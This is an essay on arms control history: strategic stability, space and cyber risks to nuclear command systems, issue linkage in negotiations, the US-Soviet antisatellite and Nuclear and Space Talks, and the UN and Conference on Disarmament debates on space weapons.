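# Cyber and outer space in great-power strategic stability talks, and what the record predicts for AI

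## Strategic stability and the reasons for widening its agenda

Strategic stability is a relationship between nuclear powers in which neither has an incentive to strike first. The United States and the Soviet Union built much of their arms control around this idea, and diplomats use the term "strategic stability dialogue" for official talks on nuclear forces and anything else that could upset the nuclear balance. Since the 1960s, governments have repeatedly tried to add newer fields of military competition to these talks, first outer space, then cyber operations, and in the last few years artificial intelligence. The outcome of each attempt depended a good deal on what each side thought "stability" covered, what kind of commitment was on offer, who took part, and which other issues the new subject was tied to.

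### What the term means

Discussions of strategic stability usually start with a joint statement that the American and Soviet presidents adopted at their Washington summit on 1 June 1990. The full text, published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1990), lists aims for the two governments' next round of negotiations but does not formally define the term. The governments wanted agreements that would "improve survivability, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and set a suitable relationship between offensive and defensive arms. *Cyber Transparency and the Restoration of U.S.-Russian Strategic Stability* (Behrens, 2024) quotes a one-line definition from the statement, "strategic relationship that eliminates the incentives for a first nuclear strike". Those words do not appear in the official text, though they are a reasonable paraphrase of its aims.

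Survivability comes first because a state whose forces can survive an attack and still retaliate (strategists call this a second strike) has no need to fire early, and its opponent has nothing to gain by attacking. The more technical aims follow from that. The two governments wanted fewer warheads on each missile because missiles with many warheads give a large advantage to whoever fires first. If every missile carries ten warheads and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo, one missile can destroy five others carrying fifty warheads. With one warhead on each missile, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy one.

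Missile defences can also restore the incentive to strike first, because a shield too thin to stop a full attack might still stop the weakened retaliation of a country that has already lost most of its forces. Washington and Moscow accepted this logic in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted such shields. In a 1999 joint statement, printed in GovInfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1999), they still called the treaty "a cornerstone of strategic stability". The United States withdrew three years later.

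Analysts usually distinguish two kinds of strategic stability. *Arms Control Tomorrow*, a report for the Arms Control Association (Bugos, 2023), uses "crisis stability" for a situation in which nuclear-armed states see no incentive to launch a first strike, and "arms race stability" for one in which they see no incentive to build up their strategic forces. Leaders make crisis decisions in hours or minutes but buy weapons over years, and one kind of stability can exist without the other. For example, two states may each trust their hidden submarines to survive an attack tomorrow and still keep building weapons, because each fears what the other's defences will be able to do in fifteen years.

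Strategic stability also has a broader meaning than the nuclear one described so far, and the difference between the two has caused trouble in negotiations. In *Strengthening the OSCE's Role in Strategic Stability*, a memo on the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe, Favaro (2022) starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's Cold War account, which had the same two components. Favaro argues that the concept now covers all five military domains (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace). Russian and Chinese officials also use the phrase broadly, to cover missile defence, long-range conventional weapons, weapons in space and sometimes the conduct of great powers in general.

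The agenda depends on how "strategic stability" is defined. On the narrow reading, a cyber operation belongs only if it could affect nuclear forces or the decision to use them. On the broad reading, almost any hostile use of a computer network could qualify, so a government that accepts the broad title for a set of talks may find it has agreed to a very long list of subjects. Bugos notes that "strategic stability" and even "warhead" have meant different things to the two sides in US–Russian arms control, which has affected how agreements are negotiated and carried out.

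Still, the narrow meaning never excluded new technology. In 1990 the two governments agreed to keep negotiating about space, to take account of "development of new technologies", and to look for measures to prevent a war starting through accident, miscalculation or "unexpected technological breakthrough".

### How space and cyber operations reach nuclear forces

Satellites are the most direct link between space and nuclear risk. The United States relies on them to detect missile launches and to carry orders to its nuclear forces, and many of the same satellites also support conventional operations. Arie's *New Domains and Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, uses the common term "entanglement" for this overlap. In a conventional war, one side might disable an enemy satellite for the limited, non-nuclear purpose of weakening the air and missile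 defences it helps to direct. The enemy would see that it had lost part of its warning of a nuclear attack, which is also what it would see in the opening minutes of a first strike.

Milder interference can also mislead. Arie points out that jamming a satellite's signal is cheap and fairly easy, and that the victim may struggle to tell it from ordinary disturbance. Bugos adds that when a spacecraft approaches another country's satellite, the manoeuvre reveals little about its purpose, because a vehicle that can repair a satellite could also steal one.

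A network that carries orders to nuclear forces is an obvious target for cyber espionage in peacetime. Spies and saboteurs both have to get into the network and stay there. Bugos separates breaches of confidentiality, in which outsiders read data, from breaches of integrity, in which they alter or erase it, and breaches of availability, in which they lock out the rightful users. A defender who finds an intruder learns almost nothing about which of these the intruder intended. The discovery may lead to an angry protest in a calm year, but in a crisis, a government that suspects it is about to lose the ability to order retaliation has a reason to act while it still can.

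Arie reports an argument by the political scientists Erica Lonergan and Keren Yarhi-Milo that if the United States launched a cyber attack on Russian nuclear command systems, meant only as a warning, Moscow might take it for a real attack. Even if Russia held back from using nuclear weapons, it would probably put its forces in a more threatening posture or give more commanders the authority to fire. Either step would make an accidental launch more likely.

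Little of this is publicly known to have happened. Arie knows of no successful break-in to a nuclear weapons system, and of no state that has fired an antisatellite (ASAT) missile at another state's satellite. The cyber record does include some near cases. In the 1990s investigators found that flaws in the radio system carrying launch orders to American missile submarines could have let outsiders take over a Navy transmitter in Maine. In 2020 hackers broke into the network of the agency that maintains US nuclear warheads, but not into the weapons. Stuxnet, the malware that physically damaged more than 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, probably arrived on a USB stick, so keeping a system off the internet does not make it safe.

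A serious counterargument is that fear of retaliation restrains these attacks. A government that knows its enemy might trace a strike on nuclear command systems, and might answer with nuclear weapons, has a strong reason to leave those systems alone. Arie takes this argument seriously but also cites David Gompert and Phillip Saunders of the US National Defense University, who expect the restraint between the United States and China to be incomplete because satellites and networks strengthen the opponent's conventional forces, so neither military will want to give up the option of attacking them. Favaro, drawing on the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge's study of Cold War cases, holds that technology can worsen a conflict but seldom starts an escalation on its own. That seems about right. The routes to nuclear war through space and cyberspace are plausible, but no war between nuclear powers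 has yet tested them, which also helps explain why governments have disagreed for so long about how urgent the danger is.

### Limits, norms and confidence-building measures

Governments can try to reduce these risks in three ways. A capability limit restricts what a state may possess or deploy, such as the number of its missiles. A behaviour norm restricts what a state may do with what it has. Bugos suggests, for example, that the United States could agree with Russia or with China not to attack each other's nuclear command systems by cyber means. Each side would keep its hackers and their tools but would not use them for such attacks. A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a usually voluntary step, such as a hotline or a notification before an exercise, that makes misunderstanding less likely without restricting weapons or their use.

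A treaty can contain limits, norms or both, and so can a political declaration, which is not legally binding. The 1990 statement combined different types of commitment. The two sides planned binding reductions in long-range weapons under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which they were then finishing. They also agreed to a confidence-building measure (CBM), under which each would tell the other at the start of every year how many such weapons it expected to have at the end of that year.

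The types differ most in how a state can detect cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union planned to verify their missile reductions with on-site inspections, cooperative measures and "national technical means", the treaty phrase for a state's own satellites and sensors. Software is harder to monitor than a missile silo, which is large and stays in one place. Favaro lists the difficulty of counting and monitoring newer military technologies among the main obstacles to controlling them by treaty. A norm can avoid the counting problem if a breach is visible. Blowing up a satellite leaves debris that other countries can track, whereas an intrusion into a command network may go unnoticed for years.

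In the workshops behind Bugos's report, some participants repeatedly doubted that states would keep to a norm once a war had begun. Others answered that an agreed norm at least lets everyone recognise when a state has behaved irresponsibly. CBMs require less of states and so are easier to agree on. Favaro argues that they can prepare the way for a treaty, support one, or partly stand in for one. Their weakness is that they depend on goodwill even when it is scarce, since a hotline, for example, is useful only if the other side answers.

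### Where states talk, and what consensus does there

In bilateral talks, two governments can bargain in private, and no third country can block the result. Either government can also end the talks for unrelated reasons. When Behrens wrote in October 2024, Russia was refusing strategic stability talks as long as the United States supported Ukraine.

The Conference on Disarmament (CD) in Geneva is the standing multilateral body for negotiating arms control treaties. It has 65 member states and acts only by consensus. This rule covers procedure as well as substance, so a single member can block the yearly programme of work and prevent negotiations from starting.

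The UN General Assembly can set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), whose members come from perhaps fifteen to twenty-five states. A GGE studies a subject and issues a report, but does not write treaties. The report requires consensus, so one expert can block it, though not the discussion. The agreed wording tends to be vague as a result, but its great merit is that every rival in the group has accepted it. An open-ended working group (OEWG) admits every UN member state, which gives it a broader claim to speak for the world. It usually works by consensus too, so many more states can block agreement. The General Assembly itself decides by vote. A majority can pass a resolution over a great power's objections but cannot oblige that power to comply.

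### Three ways to add a subject

A government that wants space or cyber operations on the agenda of nuclear talks can make a nuclear agreement depend on the new subject, a tactic called issue linkage. This uses the other side's interest in a nuclear agreement as leverage on the new subject, but the nuclear agreement could fail if the new subject proves too hard. Behrens proposes a mild version, in which the United States and Russia would agree on cyber confidence-building measures as part of a wider deal that also prolonged New START, their last treaty limiting nuclear forces, then due to expire in 2026.

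The new subject can also be a separate item in the same talks. In 1990 the two governments planned to complete START within the year and to continue discussing missile defence and space in the same Geneva framework, which dated from the Nuclear and Space Talks of 1985. Neither item formally had to wait for the other, but when worsening relations disrupt shared talks, they disrupt every item on the agenda.

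The two governments can instead open a parallel channel with its own officials and timetable. American and Russian officials, for instance, agreed on their 2013 cyber measures through a joint presidential commission, outside any nuclear arms negotiation. A parallel channel can make progress while nuclear talks are stuck. But its negotiators have little to trade, because the concessions the other side most wants are handled in other talks.

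### The arithmetic of linkage

Negotiators tend to dislike linkage when the other side proposes it. During the talks on removing medium-range nuclear missiles from Europe, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev complained that the West was creating "an endless chain of more and more linkages". Air & Space Forces Magazine replied that the missiles were already connected to other issues, above all the Soviet bloc's larger conventional forces, and that the only question was whether to recognise those connections in the bargaining.

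Scholars have viewed issue linkage more favourably, though with reservations. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most of the well-publicised cases looked like attempts to use bargaining power from one field in another. They drew a different rationale from the economics of exchange, in which linkage benefits both sides. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, combined the two ideas by treating the list of issues as a choice negotiators make. He argued that adding or removing an issue can create or enlarge the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. It can also shrink or eliminate that zone, or let one side use its power to gain at the other's expense.

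An invented example shows all of these effects. States X and Y are negotiating, and each scores a deal relative to no agreement, which counts as zero. Issue A is a cap on a missile that Y has in large numbers. Issue B is a limit on missile defences, in which X leads. Issue C is a ban on certain cyber tools that X depends on heavily.

| Package (invented figures) | Result for X | Result for Y | Outcome |
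|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | +4 | −1 | Y refuses |
| B alone | −2 | +3 | X refuses |
| A and B | +2 | +2 | Both accept |
| A, B and C | −3 | +4 | X refuses |

A and B can pass only together, because each state gives way on the issue that matters less to it. X gains 4 on A and loses 2 on B, while Y loses 1 on A and gains 3 on B. McKibben (2008), in *The Effects of Issue Linkage on State Bargaining Strategies*, calls such patterns "offsetting". Suppose Y then asks for C, which is worth −5 to X and +2 to Y. Adding C would raise Y's total from 2 to 4 but lower X's from 2 to −3, so X would reject the package. If Y will not drop C, both end up with nothing.

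The result changes if Y has enough power to make X lose 4 points if there is no deal, say by threatening a large new deployment. X will then accept the package at −3 because it loses less. Linkage works for Y, but X has good reason to get out of the agreement later.

Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, criticized scholars for asserting that linkage helps bring about agreements on the evidence of a few case studies. He compared successful and failed negotiations over European military alliances between 1860 and 1945, and found that offers to add trade to the bargain raised the chance of agreement. The result is encouraging, but those governments were seeking allies and added something attractive to the deal, whereas rivals who add cyber weapons to a nuclear negotiation are more often adding an issue like C.

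The example also leaves out difficulties that real negotiators face. Sebenius warned that a larger package can bring unintended complexity and unforeseen connections between issues, and that it takes more bargaining and more information. He applied the same analysis to adding parties, each of which adds a column to the table. Under a consensus rule no column may show a loss, and the CD's table would have 65 columns. With cyber weapons, it may be impossible to fill in the figures. X cannot explain what it would lose from C without describing its tools, and Y could then start repairing the weaknesses those tools exploit.

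## Space in the superpower nuclear talks, 1963–1991

Washington and Moscow accepted their first binding rule about weapons in space in 1963, nine years before they limited any missile. By 1972 they had four agreements that kept certain weapons out of orbit or gave some satellites limited protection. They later tried to go further, first in separate talks on antisatellite weapons and then by tying space to nuclear cuts, but agreed on no new limit on space weapons.

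### Four agreements, 1963–1972

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear weapon tests "or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. Both superpowers' militaries had a practical reason to accept it, because an American nuclear test high above the Pacific in 1962 had crippled several satellites, including Britain's first. But the treaty did not ban building nuclear antisatellite weapons. *ASAT Arms Control* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1985), a history written for the US Congress, describes two American systems, one on Kwajalein Atoll in 1963 and 1964 and one on Johnston Island from 1964 until 1970. The United States could still practise with the missiles, but could not explode their warheads in space.

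Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to place in orbit "any objects carrying nuclear weapons or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction". It does not ban satellites armed with conventional explosives, nor does it ban antisatellite weapons fired from the ground or from aircraft. Even a nuclear-armed interceptor falls outside the ban if it flies directly to its target without entering orbit. Article IX asks states to consult before activities that might cause harmful interference with other countries' peaceful activities in space, but the Office of Technology Assessment thought the wording too vague to be of much use as arms control.

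The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 was a confidence-building measure. Article 3 requires each government to notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications, when either could create a risk of nuclear war. A government whose warning satellite suddenly fails must therefore report the failure to the country it most suspects of causing it. The agreement does not restrict the weapons that could cause such a failure.

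The ABM Treaty of 1972 took longer, partly because Soviet leaders were slow to accept that a defence could be dangerous. The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev (2023), in *On Libya, Antimissile Defense, as Well as Other Autobiographical Events*, recalls that in March 1966 Moscow told its ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, to sound out the Americans on limiting missile defences, but only in a package with limits on offensive weapons. The American official he met was unenthusiastic about the package. In public, Soviet leaders kept opposing any limit on defences, including at Premier Alexei Kosygin's meeting with President Lyndon Johnson in 1967. Moscow had therefore raised the idea of bargaining over offence and defence together almost twenty years before the Geneva talks of 1985, although it was hardly pressing the idea then.

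The two governments promised in Article V of the finished treaty not to develop, test or deploy missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The ban depended on what a weapon could do, so it covered an antisatellite weapon only if the weapon could also stop a long-range missile in flight. The treaty gave no criteria for judging this, and the omission mattered more as technology advanced. By 1984 the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was telling Congress that the same beam weapons might work against both satellites and missiles.

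Article XII set a norm of behaviour. Each side would use its own national technical means (NTM) to check the other's compliance, and neither would interfere with the other's NTM.

### Why protecting NTM suited both sides

In February 1963 the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, announced that his forces had the task of combating reconnaissance of the country from space. In 1972 his government promised not to interfere with reconnaissance satellites as long as they were verifying compliance with a treaty.

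By then both countries used satellites to count each other's missiles. Moscow would not admit inspectors to its missile bases, so Washington could not have accepted a treaty without satellites to verify it. Moscow got a treaty that kept foreign inspectors off Soviet soil. Each side also risked losing its own satellites if it attacked the other's. The vague wording also let the United States protect reconnaissance satellites that it still officially kept secret, because nobody had to list the satellites that counted as NTM.

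But the protection covered only satellites used for verification, not those that supported combat forces, and it did not stop either side from building anti-satellite weapons. The Press (1978), a New Zealand newspaper, carried a report from Helsinki that most of the 1,500 military satellites launched by then, many no longer in orbit, fell outside the pledge.

The pledge also gave Washington a reason to connect antisatellite weapons with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the negotiations on long-range nuclear forces. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Shulman, 1977), a State Department adviser's note of a meeting that October, records Secretary of State Cyrus Vance telling Dobrynin that members of Congress had questioned him at length about whether the United States could go on monitoring SALT from space. Vance said the forthcoming proposal on antisatellite limits would have a significant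 bearing on ratification.

### The antisatellite talks, 1978–79

The Soviet Union tested a "hunter-killer" satellite between 1968 and 1971 and resumed testing in 1976. The weapon moved close to its target in orbit and exploded. It could reach low-flying reconnaissance satellites but not the communications and warning satellites some 23,000 miles up. The United States had nothing comparable in service in 1976, and not everyone in Washington wanted to negotiate over antisatellite weapons. That year, an advisory panel to the National Security Council said that nobody could verify a ban on possessing them and advised against delaying an American weapon for the sake of talks, according to a record published by the State Department.

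President Jimmy Carter pursued both arms control and military programmes in space. In March 1977 he said publicly that he had proposed to Moscow that the two countries give up the chance to destroy each other's observation satellites. That same month, the Pentagon announced that it was speeding up its military space programmes. A directive by Carter (1978) then called for an end to restrictions on American testing in space. The historians Yungblud and Zboyev (2019), in *Soviet-American Talks 1978–1979 on Prohibition of Antisatellite Weapons*, conclude that American diplomats were meant to extract Soviet concessions without offering anything equivalent. That is a little harsh on the diplomats, because Moscow had reason to want the planned American weapon stopped. It would home in on a satellite's heat and ram it, and was expected to be much better than the existing Soviet weapon.

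The talks opened in Helsinki on 8 June 1978 and lasted nine days. A staff memorandum in *ASAT Arms Control Paper* (1978), from the files of CIA director Stansfield Turner, describes the Soviet delegation as receptive to a mutual promise of non-interference but unprepared to discuss a comprehensive ban or a ban on testing in space. The delegation also wanted to be free to act against satellites engaged in "hostile acts". When the Americans asked whose acts it meant, it said it was worried about other countries, not the United States. The obvious candidate was China, whose satellites flew closer than American ones to the orbits used in the Soviet tests.

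At the talks in Bern, from 23 January to 16 February 1979, an answer from the Soviet negotiator, Oleg Khlestov, suggested to the Americans that the clause was aimed at the United States after all. The two sides also disagreed about which satellites to protect. Moscow wanted to cover only those belonging to the two parties, while Washington wanted to cover any satellite in which it had an interest, including those of its allies.

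The Vienna round, from 23 April to 15 June, was the longest and the most hopeful. The Soviet Union had not tested an antisatellite weapon since 19 May 1978, and the Carter administration was considering a one-year ban. *Soviets Ceased Antisatellite Testing 11 Months Ago* (Wilson, 1979), a Washington Post report, quotes Defense Secretary Harold Brown as saying that a freeze "may be feasible because neither side has tested during the last year". Some Pentagon and CIA specialists objected that there could be no symmetry until the United States had tested its own weapon, which was not due to fly before 1980. The Office of Technology Assessment later explained that a short ban would have restrained Soviet tests while American engineers continued ground research, whereas a permanent ban might have left the United States behind for good.

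The no-use pledge looked simpler. Each side would promise not to damage or destroy the other's space objects or change their trajectories. On 4 May the delegations argued for hours over the Soviet exception for "hostile acts". Robert Buchheim, the head of the American delegation, sent Washington a detailed account in *Telegram From the Embassy in Austria* (1979). Khlestov defended the exception by saying that the draft banned every effective way of stopping a satellite, so a state that kept its promise would be helpless against one being used to harm it. He said a response might be necessary within minutes or hours, while withdrawing from the agreement would take weeks or months.

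Buchheim answered that there were other ways to stop a satellite from carrying out its mission, though he declined to name any. He said that if a new danger appeared, the two governments could consult, amend the text or withdraw. He found it hard to take seriously a monster in orbit that might suddenly "devour the whole city of Cleveland", since the United States would notice the Soviet Union building one. His colleague, General Bradburn, probably made the best point of the day when he said that the exception would leave each side free to do whatever it could do without an agreement. Khlestov was right that diplomacy is slow, but a pledge that either side could suspend on its own judgement would fail in the kind of crisis it was meant for.

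Later that month Vance still hoped for a deal in time for the coming summit. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* in Moscow reports his meeting with Dobrynin on 17 May. Vance welcomed the Soviet response to an American proposal to suspend tests, and said the two sides were getting closer on which satellites to cover and had started on a joint draft. But he told Dobrynin that the "hostile acts" clause would make the agreement hollow, and offered instead to reaffirm the right of self-defence in the UN Charter.

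The Space Shuttle was another obstacle. In the *Preface* to the State Department's volume of documents on the talks, the historian Chris Tudda writes that they were hampered by the technical definition of an antisatellite capability and by Moscow's insistence on including the Shuttle. A spacecraft built to retrieve satellites from orbit could presumably retrieve another country's, and the Soviet side had introduced displacement from orbit as a prohibited act. But Washington planned to use the Shuttle to launch its government satellites, including those used to verify treaties. Soviet concern about the Shuttle continued after the talks ended. In August 1981, four months after the Shuttle's first flight, Moscow proposed a treaty against weapons in space. In a White House memo, *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, Stearman (1981) agreed with State Department analysts that the flight had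 probably prompted the proposal.

Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979, three days after the antisatellite round closed without an agreement. The delegations had agreed that either government would tell the other when it was ready to resume. According to Yungblud and Zboyev, the talks then waited for the US Senate to ratify SALT II, until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December ended them. The connection Vance had drawn in 1977 now hurt the antisatellite talks, which stopped along with the treaty they were supposed to help. The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR -- and US -- work on satellite-killers* reported that by April 1980 the Soviet Union was testing again and the US Air Force was going ahead with its own weapon.

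The invasion of Afghanistan explains why the talks did not resume, but it was not the only obstacle to an agreement. When the delegations left Vienna, they had still not agreed on the Shuttle or on "hostile acts", and the American military wanted to test its anti-satellite weapon before giving it up.

### Three linked groups in Geneva

Space returned to the agenda because of missile defence. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to find ways of shooting down nuclear missiles, including from orbit. Moscow feared that such defences would weaken its nuclear deterrent (Reitmann 2025, *The History of PAROS*). At the end of that year Soviet negotiators left the talks on medium- and long-range missiles in protest at the arrival of new American missiles in Europe.

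On 29 June 1984 Moscow proposed talks on space alone, to begin in Vienna that September, with a moratorium on testing and deployment from the opening day. Washington agreed to attend but also wanted to discuss how to restart the missile talks, and Moscow objected to combining the subjects. The White House called the space conference "an excellent idea" and said it was ready to send a delegation on 18 September (Reagan Library 1984), but no meeting took place. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that by then the two governments were really arguing over who would take the blame. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Protecting U.S. Interests at the Geneva Umbrella Talks* argued that the White House had been right to insist at first on including missiles, and had softened for fear of looking inflexible.

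In January 1985 Secretary of State George Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed to negotiate on nuclear and space arms together. The Nuclear and Space Talks opened in Geneva on 12 March with separate groups for long-range nuclear arms, intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), and defence and space. The joint communiqué committed the superpowers to resolving all the questions "in their interrelationship". Moscow took this to mean that there would be no missile cuts without limits on space weapons, while Washington wanted any group that reached agreement to be free to conclude a deal. The Conference on Disarmament set up its own committee on space the same year.

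The two governments had roughly swapped positions in six months. In 1984 the Americans wanted the talks to include missiles, and the Soviets wanted talks on space alone. Once both subjects were on one agenda, Moscow could withhold missile cuts until it got something on SDI. The link also had a military rationale, the same one behind the ABM Treaty, that the more a country cuts its missiles, the more it has to worry about the other side's defences.

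In October 1985 the Reagan administration made the problem worse by announcing a new reading of the ABM Treaty, under which space-based defences could be developed and tested if they used new technologies such as lasers. The month before, the Office of Technology Assessment had published the traditional reading, under which Article V covered future systems too. The administration said it would keep SDI within the stricter reading for the time being, but this did little to reassure Moscow.

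### Reykjavik and the word "laboratory"

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made great progress on missiles when they met at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. They agreed in outline to halve their long-range nuclear forces within five years. They also agreed to remove all INF missiles from Europe and keep 100 warheads each elsewhere. They discussed going much further over ten years, with Reagan proposing to abolish ballistic missiles and Gorbachev proposing to abolish all strategic offensive arms.

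Gorbachev offered all this as a single package. For ten years, both countries would stay in the ABM Treaty and confine research and testing of space-based defences to the laboratory. Reagan could accept the ten-year commitment but not the laboratory restriction. He wanted to continue all the research, development and testing allowed by the treaty, which his government now interpreted broadly. For Gorbachev, signing deep cuts while SDI moved into orbit would have meant facing a missile shield with fewer missiles. Neither would move, and the meeting ended without any agreement.

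It was unclear whether "laboratory" covered a test range or a facility in orbit. In 1987 Gorbachev stretched the word to include work on the ground at test sites and factories, which suggests there had been more room for compromise than either leader found at Reykjavik. Critics have argued ever since that Reagan could have accepted the restriction and given up little, because few parts of SDI were close to ready for testing in space. His side believed that Congress would stop paying for a programme confined to the laboratory.

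### How the package came apart

Early in 1986 Gorbachev indicated that an INF agreement could go ahead separately from the rest of the package, but at Reykjavik he tied it back in. In mid-February 1987 the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov, newly back from internal exile, told a Moscow conference that the Soviet Union should drop the link, because SDI would never work against a well-armed opponent. On 28 February Gorbachev separated INF again, this time for good. The INF Treaty, which he and Reagan signed on 8 December 1987, eliminated a whole class of ground-launched missiles and contained nothing about space.

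The cuts in long-range weapons planned under START stayed tied to missile defence for longer. At the 1987 summit the two leaders avoided settling the dispute. They promised to observe the ABM Treaty "as signed in 1972" while doing whatever testing it permitted, and each could interpret that wording as he liked. Washington, for its part, accused Moscow of breaking the treaty with a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Ifft (1988), in *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, reports a Soviet offer to tear down the radar, or perhaps only its equipment, if Washington gave something in return.

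In September 1989, at a meeting in Wyoming, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze agreed that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions, and he dropped the demand for an agreement on defence and space before START could be concluded. Gorbachev and President George H.W. Bush signed START on 31 July 1991. The defence and space group never produced a treaty. Moscow kept a weaker form of the link by declaring in June 1991 that START could last only as long as both sides observed the ABM Treaty.

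### Did the link delay the cuts, and did SDI buy them?

The dates partly support the complaint that linkage held up nuclear cuts. INF is the clearest case. The main numbers were in place after Reykjavik, but disagreement over SDI held up the treaty for four and a half months. Negotiators then needed another nine months to settle inspections and shorter-range missiles, and they also abolished the 100 remaining warheads. With START, the two sides argued about cruise missiles, mobile launchers and verification for nearly two years between Shevardnadze's concession and the signing, so space was not the only obstacle. The link may even have helped at the start, because Soviet negotiators had walked out in 1983 and talks on space gave Moscow a reason to return.

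SDI's supporters argue instead that the programme gave the United States the bargaining power to win those cuts. It certainly got Soviet attention. Gorbachev made a far larger offer at Reykjavik than Moscow ever had before, and he asked for limits on SDI in return. One explanation the Office of Technology Assessment gave for Soviet interest in space arms control was fear of a field in which the United States would excel.

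In 1986 Reagan refused to limit SDI in exchange for Soviet arms cuts. Gorbachev stopped making the INF treaty conditional on those limits in 1987, and did the same for START in 1989. Threats that work usually bring concessions while they are growing, but these concessions came as Congress was cutting SDI's budget and Soviet scientists were advising that cheap countermeasures could defeat it. Gorbachev also had other reasons to want fewer missiles, above all a weak economy and a wish for better relations with the West. SDI probably helped bring Moscow back to Geneva and made its opening offers more generous, but there is much less evidence that it produced the treaties.

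## The UN space debate and the dispute over what a space weapon is, 1981–2019

While Washington and Moscow argued about space in their own nuclear talks, other governments pressed for a treaty binding all countries. The UN General Assembly added an agenda item on the prevention of an arms race in outer space (PAROS), which has stayed on the agenda for more than forty years without producing a treaty. From the start, governments disagreed over whether to ban weapons stationed in space or weapons that attack satellites from anywhere, including the ground.

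### Rival resolutions and a committee, 1981–1994

In 1981 the General Assembly passed two resolutions on space weapons. One, backed by the Soviet Union and its supporters, asked the Conference on Disarmament (CD) to negotiate a ban on stationing any weapons in space, starting from the draft treaty Moscow had proposed that August. The other, sponsored by a group of Western states, called for an "effective and verifiable agreement" that dealt first with antisatellite weapons. Reitmann attributes the difference to Moscow's worry about weapons in orbit that could hit its nuclear missiles and the Western sponsors' worry about the antisatellite weapons both superpowers were developing.

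Non-aligned countries sought a compromise in 1982 with a resolution that called for negotiations but did not mention the Soviet draft. The Assembly has adopted a PAROS resolution every year since, although later versions dropped the explicit instruction to negotiate a treaty. In 1983 Moscow offered a second draft, which added a ban on using or threatening force in space. The ban partly addressed the Western interest in satellites. It also covered force used from space against targets on Earth, a provision aimed at American missile defence.

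The CD then spent three years arguing about whether to negotiate or only discuss. In 1985 it set up an ad hoc committee that was to begin with general discussion, and in ten years the committee never moved beyond that stage. Delegations proposed legal immunity for satellites and a ban on antisatellite weapons, and they discussed verification and terminology in some detail. But several Western governments held that existing space law was good enough and that there was no arms race in space to prevent. The end of the Cold War helped the superpowers finish their missile treaties but did little to advance the committee's work. By 1994 its members still could not agree that an arms race in space was coming.

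### How the Conference on Disarmament stopped

The Conference on Disarmament had to renew its space committee's mandate each year. From 1995 its members would do so only as part of a programme of work that covered all four main subjects and needed consensus. Different governments cared about different subjects. UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Holds Public Plenary* (2014) records that Egypt put nuclear disarmament first, followed by a treaty to end production of fissile material (the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in warheads). Space came third, and assurances that nuclear powers would not attack states without nuclear weapons came last.

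The United States and its allies wanted to negotiate on fissile material but were willing, at most, to discuss space. From 1999 China insisted that the Conference on Disarmament (CD) negotiate on both or on neither. The United States would not accept negotiations on space weapons in exchange for a fissile material treaty, so neither negotiation began. China relaxed its demand in 2003, but by then other disagreements were enough to keep the CD deadlocked.

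The members came closest to starting work on 29 May 2009, when they adopted a programme that provided for negotiations on fissile material and discussions on space and the other two subjects. UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Concludes Second Part of 2009 Session* (2009) describes this as the end of a twelve-year deadlock. The agreement did not last the summer, and before any group could meet, members still had to agree by consensus on who would chair the groups and when they would sit.

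Pakistan had joined the consensus in May but now wanted changes. Reaching Critical Will's *Collective security as national security* reports that Pakistan circulated its own revision of the draft decision on chairs and timetable. A new line stressed that the CD would adopt its programmes of work annually, so any member could reopen the whole bargain the following January. In August the Australian presidency gave up on consensus, according to UN Geneva (2009). France complained in the debate that "a country" had killed the hope of starting work (UN Geneva, 2009).

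Pakistan's main worry was that a ban on future production of fissile material would leave India with the larger stockpile for good. The space discussions were in the same programme, so they stopped too. Five years later Michael Møller, the CD's acting secretary-general, said that consensus there had come to mean unanimity (UN Geneva, *Conference on Disarmament Hears Statements from Dignitaries*, 2014). A member that disliked one item could hold up all four without explaining its position on the other three.

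### The Russian–Chinese draft treaty

The United States' withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in June 2002 removed the main legal barrier to missile defences in orbit. Later that month, Russia, China and five other countries gave the CD an outline for a new treaty. By then, supporters of a treaty were focusing on weapons placed in space rather than an arms race in space. A Swedish diplomat, quoted by Reaching Critical Will (2008), said in 2007 that this change was meant to escape a "linguistic and philosophical debate". American delegations had answered every proposal on an arms race in space by saying that no such race existed.

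The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, presented the full text of a draft treaty on 12 February 2008, and Russia and China revised it in June 2014. Diplomats usually call it the PPWT, after the "prevention of the placement of weapons" in its title. The parties would promise not to place weapons in space, which is a capability limit, and not to use or threaten force against space objects, which is a behaviour norm. The scope of each promise depends on three definitions.

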